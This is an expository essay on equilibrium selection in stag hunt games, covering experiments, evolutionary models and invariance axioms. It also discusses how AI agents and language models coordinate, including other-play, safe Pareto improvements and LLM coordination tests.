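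Risk dominance also switches from one equilibrium to the other at x = 3/2, because the deviation losses, 3 − x at the a-equilibrium and x at the b-equilibrium, are equal there. In the original stag hunt, x is 2, so the hunters go for hares, although both know almost exactly what the payoffs are and that they could get 4 each. The extra loss of 3 in the altered game does not affect best replies, so the cutoff stays at 3/2 and this process gives the same result in both stag hunts.

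Van Damme reports that the result does not depend on the particular distributions of x and of the errors. It requires that extreme values of x be possible. If the hunters knew from the start that x was between 0.5 and 2.5, neither action would ever be dominant, so the argument could not begin. They could play a at every observation, or b at every observation. The hunters' choice at x = 2 therefore depends on games they are sure they are not playing.

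Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown (2025), in *When less information is good enough*, studied global stag hunts in the laboratory. They were struck by how unusually well subjects had coordinated in an earlier experiment by Rankin and colleagues, where the payoffs changed every period.

### Best replies with rare mistakes

In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, published models of populations that play the same game repeatedly. In these models, players usually choose a best reply to what others did recently, but occasionally they make a mistake or experiment.

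Suppose each of 30 hunters replies to the previous period's choices. If all of them intend to play a, they switch to b only after fewer than two thirds actually play a, which takes 11 mistakes in one period. Switching from b to a takes 21 mistakes, because more than two thirds must play a. When each hunter makes a mistake with probability 0.1, the population leaves the a-equilibrium about once in 11,000 periods and the b-equilibrium about once in 170 trillion. It therefore spends almost all its time in the b-equilibrium, where the hunters hunt hares.

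More generally, just over a third of the population has to err to upset the a-equilibrium, compared with two thirds for the b-equilibrium. As mistakes become rarer, the share of time spent at the a-equilibrium approaches zero. These counts depend only on the threshold of 2/3, so they are the same in the altered stag hunt. The process therefore leads to hares in that game too, where hunting hares is the better choice for everyone.

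The population may take too long to reach the long-run equilibrium for it to matter in practice. With 300 hunters, leaving the a-equilibrium takes 101 mistakes in one period, when the average is 30, so a population that starts out hunting stags will in practice keep hunting them. Ellison showed in 1993 that the change can come much sooner if people deal only with their neighbours. Suppose the hunters live in a ring and each meets his two neighbours equally often. If two adjacent hunters hunt hares by mistake, the hunters on either side of them each have only one neighbour who plays a, which is below the threshold, so they switch to hares too. Hare hunting then spreads around the ring, however many hunters there are.

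These results also assume mistakes are equally likely at both equilibria, but people who are doing well might experiment less. Suppose hunters experiment with probability ε when everyone gets 2 but only with probability ε³ when everyone gets 4. The probability of leaving the a-equilibrium is then of order ε³³, compared with ε²¹ for the b-equilibrium, so for small ε the population mostly hunts stags. This process would behave differently in the two stag hunts, because how often people experiment depends on how much they get.

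### Copying what worked

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) replaced best replies with imitation. In a simple version of their process, hunters form random pairs each period, and in the next period everyone copies the action that earned the higher average payoff, apart from rare mistakes.

If everyone hunts hares in the original stag hunt and two hunters go for the stag by mistake, they may meet. They then get 4 each while everyone else gets 2, so the whole population switches to stags. Two mistakes are enough in a population of any size. Switching back takes mistakes by more than a fifth of the population, because a hunter who goes for hares by mistake gets at most 3, and hares do better on average only if enough stag hunters are left with nothing.

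The table shows the smallest number of mistakes that can upset each equilibrium in a population of 30.

| | Original: leave a | Original: leave b | Altered: leave a | Altered: leave b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best replies | 11 | 21 | 11 | 21 |
| Imitation after random pairing | 7 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

Under imitation, the population mostly hunts stags in the original game and hares in the altered one, so it reaches the payoff-dominant equilibrium in both. This happens because hunters who play a have met different partners from those who play b, so a loss of 3 from a partner's stag hunting lowers one group's average payoff more than the other's.

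If each hunter instead met every other hunter before anyone compared payoffs, both groups would face nearly the same mix of partners. If a share p of the population played a, stag hunters would average about 4p and hare hunters about 2 + p. The threshold would again be about 2/3, and the population would mostly hunt hares. Copying successful hunters therefore favours the payoff-dominant equilibrium only when chance gives some hunters better partners than others.

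### Slow learners

The learners in *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) know even less. Two simulated hunters play repeatedly without knowing the payoffs, and each starts by choosing either action with probability 1/2. Hares always pay 1, and the stag pays 4 if both hunt it and nothing otherwise. After each round, a hunter raises the probability p of the action he has just used to

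p + α(1 − p) × (total earned from that action so far) / (4 × rounds played so far),

where α is his learning rate.

At the highest learning rate, α = 1, a first round in which both hunt the stag raises each hunter's probability of hunting it from 0.5 to 1, so they hunt it in every later round. A hunter who starts with hares raises his probability of hunting hares to 0.625. About half of these pairs ended up hunting stags. At α = 0.1, the same first rounds raise the probability of repeating the choice only to 0.55 for stag and 0.5125 for hares, so the hunters have time to discover what happens when both hunt the stag. About 90% of these pairs ended up hunting it. Mistakes also helped fast learners, most of all when each hunter did the opposite of what he intended 20–30% of the time.

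This rule responds to payoff levels. If each hunter's payoff were 1 lower whenever his partner hunted the stag, no best reply would change. But a hare hunter whose partner hunted the stag would earn 0 instead of 1, so he would be less inclined to hunt hares again.

However, the simulation is weak evidence for payoff dominance over risk dominance. When the stag is worth four times as much as hares, hunting it is the best reply for anyone who thinks his partner will hunt it with probability above 1/4. The stag equilibrium is therefore both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and the fast learners still failed to reach it half the time.

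In an accompanying experiment, 45 pairs of people played 5,186 rounds with the same relative payoffs, also without being told what they were. Both players chose the stag in 56% of rounds and hares in 27%. In the rest, one chose the stag and the other chose a hare. Unlike the simulated hunters, however, the players could watch each other move towards one target or the other.

### Three games with the same best replies

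Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) gave people three stag hunts in which the payoff-dominant action, X, was a best reply only if the other player chose it with probability at least 0.8. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, list 192 subjects in this experiment, 64 for each game, who played for 75 rounds with randomly changing partners. The payoffs and results were:

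| A player's payoff | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose X | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| X against Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y against X | 42 | 40 | 35 |
| Both choose Y | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| Deviation loss at the X-equilibrium | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Deviation loss at the Y-equilibrium | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| **Subjects choosing X at the end** | **44%** | **25%** | **5%** |

A selection rule that satisfies best-reply invariance must make the same choice in all three games, but the subjects' behaviour differed significantly between them (p = 0.0036).

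Battalio and colleagues explained this by the strength of the incentive to choose a best reply. They measured this incentive by the optimisation premium, which here is the sum of the two deviation losses (15, 25 and 50 in the three games). If 60% of the others choose X, a player who also chooses X gives up an average of 3 in the first game, 5 in the second and 10 in the third. People notice larger losses sooner, so they should abandon X faster in the third game.

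Risk aversion can change best replies, but it does not explain this result. If utility were the square root of the money, a player would choose X only if the probability that the other player chose X exceeded about 0.94 in the first game, 0.92 in the second and 0.89 in the third. X would then be most attractive in the third game, where the fewest people chose it.

Another possible explanation is that the games also differ in how much more the X-equilibrium pays than the Y-equilibrium. The difference is 33 in the first game, 25 in the second and 5 in the third. Y also becomes safer from the first game to the third. Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen (2012) measured this by relative riskiness, which *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) defines as the range of possible payoffs from the safer action divided by the range from the riskier one. The ratio is 30/45 in the first game, 20/45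 in the second and 5/45 in the third.

Dubois and colleagues therefore ran three new games that separated the two explanations, again with 192 subjects, 75 rounds and a threshold of 0.8. The payoffs that Dal Bó and colleagues list for these games show that the two comparisons between them correspond to two of the invariance axioms:

| Comparison | Difference between the games | Effect on choices of X |
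|---|---|---|
| Same deviation losses, lower riskiness ratio | opponent-dependent constants | sharp fall |
| Larger deviation losses, same riskiness ratio | own rescaling | none found |

In the first comparison, the advantage of the X-equilibrium falls from 11 to about 2.7 times the loss from leaving it. Choices changed in this comparison and stayed the same in the second, the opposite of what should have happened if only deviation losses mattered. The subjects' choices were therefore consistent with invariance to own rescaling and inconsistent with best-reply invariance. The evidence against best-reply invariance is stronger, because with only eight sessions per game the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of scale.

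Dubois and colleagues confirmed that the optimisation premium affected how people learned. When it was larger, subjects chose best replies more often and reacted more to what had happened in earlier rounds.

### Changing only what best replies leave out

Payoffs can be decomposed into strategic, behavioural and constant parts, and best replies depend only on the strategic parts. Kendall (2019), in *Decomposing coordination failure in stag hunt games*, registered a plan to test existing models of behaviour with this decomposition, by constructing stag hunts for which those models predict the same behaviour and seeing whether people behave the same way.

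The first experiment used two games, each played for 75 rounds. In the first game, the payoffs were:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 62, 62 | 48, 51 |
| **Y** | 51, 48 | 61, 61 |

A player who deviates alone loses 11 at the X-equilibrium and 13 at the Y-equilibrium, so X is a best reply when the other player chooses X with probability above 13/24, or about 0.54. The second game had the same deviation losses and the same riskiness ratio. Any game other than the first that meets these conditions must give each player about 71 more when both choose X than when both choose Y. In the first game, the difference is 1.

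According to Silva, 64% of subjects in the first game and 81% in the second chose X in the first round. By the last round, the shares were 50% and 88%. The gap between the two groups widened even though their best replies were the same. In a rank test, the difference was significant at the 10% level in 34 of the 75 rounds.

The riskiness ratio does not capture a difference in what players want from each other. In the first game, a player who chooses Y loses 10 if the other player switches from Y to X. In the second, a player who makes that choice gains about 60 from the same switch. The ratio does not depend on whether the change is a gain or a loss, so it is equal in the two games (10/14 and about 60/84).

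Kendall's second experiment removed learning. Sixty subjects played 40 games without seeing any results between games. The games formed ten sets of four, and within each set only the behavioural part changed. Choices differed significantly between the four games in five of the ten sets (p < 0.001), but not in the other five.

The five sets that showed a difference all had thresholds of at least 0.63, while the other five had thresholds of 0.59 or less. With a threshold of 0.63 or more, X is a best reply only for a player who is fairly confident that the other will choose it. Higher payoffs at the X-equilibrium may therefore matter mainly when individual incentives clearly favour Y, which is also where payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict most strongly. The original stag hunt, with a threshold of 2/3, belongs with the sets that showed a difference.

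Silva disputes Kendall's explanation but not the results. In data on 2,528 individual choices from ten experiments, the behavioural part did not significantly predict who chose the stag, while the difference between the two equilibrium payoffs did. Kendall's games cannot separate these explanations because, when the strategic parts are fixed, the behavioural part and the payoff difference always rise and fall together.

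Who is right does not matter for best-reply invariance, because best replies do not determine the payoff difference either. Silva's own criterion compares how much the stag's payoff and the hare's safety stand out, and it fitted the data better than the older measures. Its formula uses exponentials, but stag is the likelier choice exactly when twice the difference between the equilibrium payoffs is greater than the difference between what the hare hunter and the stag hunter get when they choose differently.

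In the original stag hunt, this means comparing 2 × 2 with 3, so the stag is likelier. If each hunter loses t whenever his partner plays a, we compare 2(2 − t) with 3 − t, so the prediction changes to hares when t passes 1. Best replies stay the same, and payoff dominance switches to hares only at t = 2, so the criterion violates best-reply invariance and does not always follow payoff dominance. Silva also finds that the stag must stand out more strongly for groups to settle on it than hares must for groups to settle on them.

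### When a majority chooses the stag

Dal Bó and colleagues asked whether risk dominance predicts which action most people choose. They first combined data on 970 subjects from eight earlier experiments. In some sessions, everyone chose stag by the eighth round even though hare was risk-dominant, so risk dominance is not necessary for efficient play. In both treatments where stag was risk-dominant, a majority chose it, which suggested that risk dominance might be sufficient.

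Their own experiment ruled this out. Subjects at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Both players got 90 if both chose the stag and 60 if both chose hares. The payoffs when they chose differently varied from game to game. Five of the games are enough to show the pattern:

| Hare hunter's payoff when they differ | Stag hunter's payoff when they differ | Probability needed for the stag | Risk-dominant | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
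|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 40 | 0.80 | hares | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 40 | 0.44 | stag | 73% | 84% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.47 | stag | 59% | 40% |
| 45 | 10 | 0.53 | hares | 43% | 19% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.43 | stag | 63% | 57% |

In the third game, the stag equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but most subjects were choosing hare by the end. In the first game, stag is a best reply only for a player who is at least 80% sure that the other will choose stag, yet 58% of choices across all rounds were stag, and half of the subjects chose it in the last round.

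The second and fifth games have almost the same threshold, but 84% of subjects chose stag in the last round of the second game and 57% did in the fifth. The stag equilibrium is better by 30 in both games. The deviation losses are 25 and 20 in the second game and 65 and 50 in the fifth, so in the fifth this advantage is much smaller relative to what a player can lose by miscoordinating. A prediction based only on best replies would have given similar shares for the two games, with slightly more stag hunting in the fifth.

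The threshold still helps predict choices. In both the old and the new data, more people chose the stag when it was a best reply to a larger range of beliefs, and this relationship grew stronger with experience. But in the fifth game, stag choices rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

Dal Bó and colleagues checked whether attitudes to risk were responsible by running some sessions in which the payoffs were percentage chances of winning a fixed $35 prize. A subject who prefers a higher chance of winning should maximise their expected payoff in these sessions, however much they dislike risk. By the last round, choices in these sessions did not differ significantly from those in the ordinary sessions in any of the 16 games.

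The number of games on the screen mattered much more. Dal Bó and colleagues had other subjects play only one of the 16 games for 15 rounds, with the same payoffs. In both games tested this way, many more subjects chose the stag than when the game was one of 16. In one of them, the share choosing the stag rose with experience even though the hare was risk-dominant. The share also stayed high when the researchers expanded each single game to five actions, so complexity did not seem to be the reason for the difference.

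This result counts against any selection rule as a description of how people play, including one that uses payoff levels. The game was the same in both treatments, so a rule must choose the same equilibrium in both. Jagau cites such context effects as one reason game theorists still cannot predict coordination even in simple cases. Experimenters have had difficulty separating the effects of payoff dominance and risk dominance from those of feedback and repetition.

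### From behaviour to a norm

None of these experiments gave subjects the shared theory that Harsanyi and Selten assume. A subject's choice of hares because he doubts his partner is therefore not evidence against their recommendation. Similarly, if most subjects chose the stag, a defender of risk dominance could reply that they were lucky to have partners who also chose it.

The evolutionary models have a similar limit. They describe where a population ends up after many mistakes, and the result depends on assumptions about who meets whom and who experiments. The fact that a population of 30 would hunt hares most of the time gives two hunters who meet once no reason to do so.

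Experiments can, however, test the claims about people that each side relies on. Most subjects in the experiment by Battalio and colleagues ended up choosing Y, even in the game where the X-equilibrium paid 45 and the Y-equilibrium paid 12. This counts against the claim, often made by supporters of payoff dominance, that the choice is obvious when one equilibrium is better for everyone. In the experiments by Kendall and by Dubois and colleagues, choices changed when individual incentives did not. A defender of best-reply invariance may say that people's expectations can only come from those incentives, and these results count against that.

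The evidence also matters to anyone playing against real people. In the third of the five games, both payoff dominance and risk dominance select the stag. But if 40% of the others choose it, as in the last round, the stag yields 48 on average and hares yield 54. A rational player who knows these frequencies should choose hares.

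## Which invariances a rule shared by AI agents could demand

Designers could give AI agents a selection rule that both players know and follow, which the laboratory subjects lacked. The designers would have to agree on the rule before their agents meet, and no rule can satisfy every axiom.

### Four combinations of axioms

Designers can choose from at least four logically consistent combinations of axioms. Under all four, changing names or rescaling a player's own payoffs doesn't affect the rule's choice, but the combinations differ in how they treat the two stag hunts and how well they fit subgame consistency.

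| Combination | Original stag hunt | Altered stag hunt | What it gives up | Subgame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance first, then risk dominance | a | b | best-reply invariance | if payoff dominance applies only to the smallest pieces |
| Risk dominance throughout | b | b | payoff dominance | if best-reply invariance applies to one stage at a time |
| Sets of equilibria, with strong invariances | both remain | both remain | a single answer | only in a weaker form |
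| Payoff dominance only among agents with identical payoffs | no answer | b | all games with differing payoffs | unless equally good options differ only in name |

A rule that puts payoff dominance first conflicts with subgame consistency even when only two agents play. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma, see the result, and then play the original stag hunt. In one equilibrium, both cooperate and then hunt the stag, but they would hunt hares if either had defected. A defector would gain 1 in the first stage and lose 2 in the second, so neither defects and each gets 2 + 4 = 6.

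Subgame consistency rules this equilibrium out. The stag hunt after a defection is the same game as the stag hunt after cooperation, so a rule that selects *a* in one must select it in the other. Without the threat of hunting hares after a defection, both agents defect, and each gets 1 + 4 = 5. Harsanyi and Selten's solution is to apply payoff dominance only to the smallest pieces of a game, which means accepting the payoff of 5.

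Using risk dominance throughout preserves best-reply invariance, but this axiom also conflicts with subgame consistency if it applies to complete plans for games with several stages. In a battle of the sexes where the first player can instead leave with 2, staying and then yielding gives her at most 1, so it is never a best reply. If her payoff from yielding when the second player insists is lowered from 1 to −1, every best reply in the whole game stays the same, but within the battle she now does better to insist whatever he does. He therefore yields, and she stays and gets 3.

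Best-reply invariance requires the same choice in the version with the original payoffs. Subgame consistency then requires her to insist and him to yield when they play the battle alone. If he can leave instead, he must insist and she must yield by the same argument. No rule that selects a single equilibrium can therefore satisfy both axioms. Designers can avoid the contradiction by applying best-reply invariance to one stage at a time. If every stage is a two-player, two-action game, the agents can solve the last stage by risk dominance and work backwards.

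A rule that selects sets of equilibria, as Kohlberg and Mertens do, can satisfy stronger invariances, but it does not determine what two agents should play in a stag hunt. It can also violate subgame consistency, because an outside option can affect how the agents play a later stage.

Designers can also restrict payoff dominance to agents that always receive the same payoff. If each stage has a single best outcome, this restriction fits subgame consistency well, because a plan that is best for everyone overall can also be best for everyone from each later point onwards. The restricted rule does not cover games where payoffs differ, such as the original stag hunt. If designers use best-reply invariance to extend it to other two-player, two-action games, they get risk dominance.

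### Agents that differ in their rule or their model

The next two examples are hypothetical. In the first, two companies send agents into the original stag hunt. One agent follows payoff dominance, plays a and gets 0, while the other follows risk dominance, plays b and gets 3. They would have got 4 each if both had followed payoff dominance, and 2 each if both had followed risk dominance. Testing the two agents together on the altered stag hunt would not reveal the problem, because both rules select b there.

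The choice of a rule is therefore also a stag hunt, with the same payoffs and threshold. A company should choose payoff dominance only if it is more than 2/3 sure that the other company will. Unlike the hunters, companies can negotiate and sign contracts before their agents play.

In the second illustration, both agents follow payoff dominance, but either may have the wrong model of the game. A mistaken agent believes that each player loses 3 whenever the other plays a, so it sees the altered stag hunt and plays b. The other agent plays a only if it sees the true game, so an agent that sees the true game should play a only if it is more than 2/3 sure that the other sees it too.

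If each agent independently makes the mistake with probability e and follows payoff dominance in the game it sees, each gets 4 − 5e + 3e² on average.

| Probability of the mistake | Average payoff under payoff dominance | Gain from a over b for an agent that sees the true game |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.76 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 3.53 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 2.94 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 2.25 | −0.50 |

This mistake does not affect agents that follow risk dominance, because they play b in both games. But they get only 2 each instead of a possible 4. If the chance of a mistake is 50%, payoff dominance still gives the agents more than 2 on average, but an agent that sees the true game would do better to break the rule and play b.

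Risk dominance is unaffected only by mistakes that leave best replies unchanged. Suppose one agent believes that a hunter who hunts hares alone gets 1, when the correct payoff is 3. It then calculates deviation losses of 3 at the a-equilibrium and 2 at the b-equilibrium, so it plays a. If the other agent has the correct payoffs and plays b, the mistaken agent gets nothing.

Opponent-dependent constants are easy to lose because some software removes them on purpose. According to *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, researchers have used such changes to turn games into ones that fast equilibrium solvers can handle. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) describes nontrivial two-player, two-action games by two angles instead of eight payoffs. The method removes each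 player's payoff scale and any constants that depend on the opponent's action, so both stag hunts have the same two angles. An agent that received only these angles could find the equilibria but could not tell which one was better for both players.

### Coordination without labels

Much AI research on coordination between strangers concerns agents with identical payoffs. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ask which learning method designers should agree on if they cannot train their agents together and the agents will meet in games that nobody knows in advance. This problem is called zero-shot coordination because the agents have to succeed the first time they meet.

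The usual training method is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Suppose two agents each choose one of ten levers and get nothing unless they choose the same one. The reward for matching is 1 on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, but an agent from another training run will probably settle on a different one. If nothing distinguishes the nine levers, two such agents match one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. They do much better if both choose the tenth lever and get 0.9.

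Other-play finds this solution by training each agent with partners whose view of the game has random labels. For two agents with policies π₁ and π₂, it maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ,

where J is the common payoff and each φ is a renaming that leaves the game unchanged. Other-play therefore imposes invariance to renaming first and looks for the highest payoff only among the policies that remain. The 1988 theory selects the option worth 9 in the game where matching is worth 10, 10 or 9 for a similar reason.

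Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Other-play raised the second score to 15.32. When the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable, those from different runs averaged 17.65 together without other-play and 22.07 with it. Twenty people from a board game club also did better with an agent trained by other-play, averaging 15.75, than with one trained by self-play, averaging 9.15.

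Ignoring labels does not always leave a single best policy. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the agents get 1 if they choose the same lever and −1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. They have to choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Either plan gives an average total of 0.5. But if one agent learns to repeat and the other to switch, the average is −0.5.

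Treutlein and colleagues fix this with a tie-breaking function, which scores the candidate policies without using labels. Each designer trains several policies and keeps the one with the highest score. In their experiments, every designer computed the scores with the same randomly weighted neural network. They prove that other-play with tie-breaking is the best possible solution to the formal problem of coordinating without labels.

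They also consider this result unsatisfactory, because a shared random network is the kind of arbitrary convention the agents are supposed to do without. They suggest a stricter problem in which designers may agree on general ideas, such as preferring to repeat what worked, but not on code, parameters or random seeds. But the line between a general idea and a detail is vague, so the stricter problem has no formal definition.

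Their comparison with Harsanyi and Selten also shows a drawback of subgame consistency. Suppose the game has ten levers instead of two. Other-play then has a single best policy, in which both agents repeat their choice after a match and, after a mismatch, each picks at random between the two levers they have just used. In the 1988 theory, the second round has its own symmetries, so the agents must choose among all ten levers at random again, even after a match. Their average total is −1.6, compared with −0.7 under other-play. Subgame consistency requires this because the second round is the same game whatever happened in the first, so agents that want to build on a lucky match have to give up the axiom.

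The stricter problem raises the question of whether other-play still works when designers implement it differently. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tests this by training agents with 22 versions of the method, which differ in details such as network design and learning schedule. Eleven versions produced competent agents, which averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. Agreement on the method was therefore enough in this experiment, but the experiment covered only one game, and the same team wrote all the versions.

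Another limit is that other-play can help only as far as a game has symmetries to exploit. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) therefore adds shared attention as a further signal agents can use to coordinate, much as two people can meet at a landmark they both see. This approach departs from the postulate that a recommendation depends only on the game's structure.

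*Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) extends other-play to agents with different payoffs. Each agent maximises its own average payoff under random renamings of everyone's policies. This prevents arbitrary choices between symmetric options, but it does not select an equilibrium in the original stag hunt. The only renaming that preserves that game swaps the two hunters, and this swap leaves both strict equilibria unchanged. Designers who want their agents to coordinate there still have to choose between payoff dominance and risk dominance.

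### Safe improvements without a selection rule

Some researchers try to make agents better off without deciding which equilibrium they should play. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers people who let representatives play a game for them. By default, each person tells their representative to play as well as possible. A safe Pareto improvement is a joint change to these instructions that is guaranteed to leave no one worse off, and the guarantee doesn't require estimating how likely the representatives are to play each equilibrium.

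Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". Instead of using a selection rule, they assume that removing a strictly dominated action does not change how agents play. They also assume that agents play two games in corresponding ways if the games are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in names and in the rescaling of each player's own payoffs.

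Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version of Chicken to show how this works:

| | dare | swerve | concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Only the second player can concede, and that player always does better by swerving than by conceding. Without "concede", the game still has two strict equilibria, and each player prefers the one in which the other swerves. They may not agree on what would happen if they played, so they cannot easily agree on a fair replacement.

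They can instead agree to play a game with tokens. Each secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve", and a binding agreement then determines what they do in the real game. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the real actions are "dare" and "concede", which pay 8 and 0, and the first player transfers 3 to the second. If both write "dare", they use a lottery that gives each an average of −2. Similar agreements cover the other cases:

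| | token "dare" | token "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **token "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **token "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff v from the original game has become 0.5v + 2.5. This is an own rescaling, so the players should choose tokens as they would have chosen the real actions. No payoff has fallen and most have risen, so the players can accept the agreement without knowing which equilibrium they would have played.

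*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formally states the assumption about isomorphic games, which is weaker than isomorphism invariance for a selection rule. If several renamings link two games, the outcomes have to match under only one of them. The agents may therefore favour one player in the battle of the sexes, whereas a selection rule that satisfies isomorphism invariance must choose the mixed equilibrium.

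Safe Pareto improvements do not assume best-reply invariance, because isomorphism does not allow adding constants to a player's payoffs that depend on the opponent's action. Adding that assumption would make many more changes safe. Suppose an outsider gives the row hunter in the original stag hunt 2.01 whenever his partner hunts hares. This makes no outcome worse for either hunter and leaves the best replies unchanged, so hunters who follow a best-reply-invariant rule play as before and neither is worse off.

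Under a rule that puts payoff dominance first, the same gift lowers the partner's payoff from 4 to 2. The row hunter now gets 4.01 at the b-equilibrium and 4 at the a-equilibrium. Neither strict equilibrium is better for both players, so the rule uses risk dominance instead and selects b. Designers who want to improve games for their agents by adding payments therefore have a practical reason to prefer best-reply invariance.

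Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) prove that checking whether a change is safe is co-NP-complete for arbitrary assumptions about how agents play different games, but they give an efficient method for many natural assumptions, including the two above. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let players destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or make contracts with outsiders. In randomly generated games, these options made safe improvements more common and larger, especially when players could pay each other.

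The players can also let computer programs act for them and respond to each other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that renegotiate. They first compute the default outcome, then switch to another if it would be better for everyone. In the first illustration above, one player plays a and the other plays b by default, for payoffs of 0 and 3, and the programs could switch to both playing a, for 4 each. They could do the same if both would otherwise hunt hares. But this requires commitments that the other side can rely on, which players cannot make in the games Harsanyi and Selten's theory covers.

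### What trained systems choose

Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Deep Learning Across Games*, trained two neural networks, one as the row player and one as the column player, on a new random game at every step. Each network adjusted its parameters to reduce its squared regret, where regret is how much more the best action would have earned against the other network's strategy. The networks learned to play approximately a Nash equilibrium in all games. In two-player, two-action games with several equilibria, they selected the risk-dominant one.

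Regret depends only on how a player's own actions compare. Suppose a hunter hunts hares while his partner plays a with probability 0.9. In the original stag hunt, he expects 2.9 but would have expected 3.6 from playing a. In the altered game, he expects 0.2 but would have expected 0.9. His regret is 0.7 in both games, so training of this kind never rewards the networks for treating them differently. This explains why the training does not push the networks to learn payoff dominance. It does not explain why they select risk-dominant equilibria, because both strict equilibria have zero regret.

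Language models receive a game as text, which includes names that a selection rule is supposed to ignore. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested models in nine games with common payoffs. In one of them, a player called Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can stop for a reward of 1, give up 5 to show the animal to her partner, Bob, or signal to him by turning a light on or leaving it off. Bob can then stop for 0.5 or guess the animal, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

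The players would get 10 if they had agreed on a code for the light. But "on" can mean "cat" or "dog", and nothing in the payoffs favours either code. Two players without an agreement should therefore show the animal, which guarantees them 5. Pairs of different models often scored well below that. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" to mean "cat" while GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog", and both models wrote in their reasoning that their choice was the usual or natural one.

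The models' choices also changed when Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light. GPT models chose to show the animal more often, and Qwen3-14B less often. The payoffs were the same, so these models did not satisfy even invariance to renaming. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy did not help. After this instruction, GPT-5.2 showed the animal in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and in the rest it turned the light on, whichever animal it saw.

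Agents can also choose by label rather than by payoff. In another game, models wrote programs that could coordinate on a lever that paid 1.01 or on one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Either choice would work if all the agents made it, but agents that used different criteria failed to coordinate.

Hayler and colleagues then instructed the models, in a short shared text on how to coordinate, to avoid any plan that relies on an arbitrary convention, such as a signalling code that an equivalent one could replace. This instruction expresses invariance to renaming. With it, the models consistently chose to show the animal. It reduced coordination failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It was less effective for models that wrote programs, and it sometimes made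 agents choose a safe option when they could have formed a convention during play.

An automatic search produced a shorter text telling models to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner. This instruction is closer to risk dominance, since it favours actions that are good replies to a wide range of beliefs. Grok 4.1 Fast coordinated better with this text than with the handwritten one.

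Greater ability has not reliably solved the problem. In the game with the cat and the dog, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 show the animal more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) sets a related test, in which identical models play one round with no history or communication, and treats scores above the Nash level as evidence that the models coordinate in some other way.

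The games that Hayler and colleagues used cannot show whether a language model follows payoff dominance or best-reply invariance when the two conflict, because the agents always have identical payoffs. A direct test would give a model both stag hunts, with neutral names for the actions and the same information about its partner. A model that plays a in the original and b in the altered game responds to payoff changes that do not affect best replies, as the people in Kendall's experiments did. A model that plays b in both behaves like Condorelli and Furlan's networks. The research for this section did not include a search for such tests, or for other experiments with language models in stag hunts, so they may already exist.
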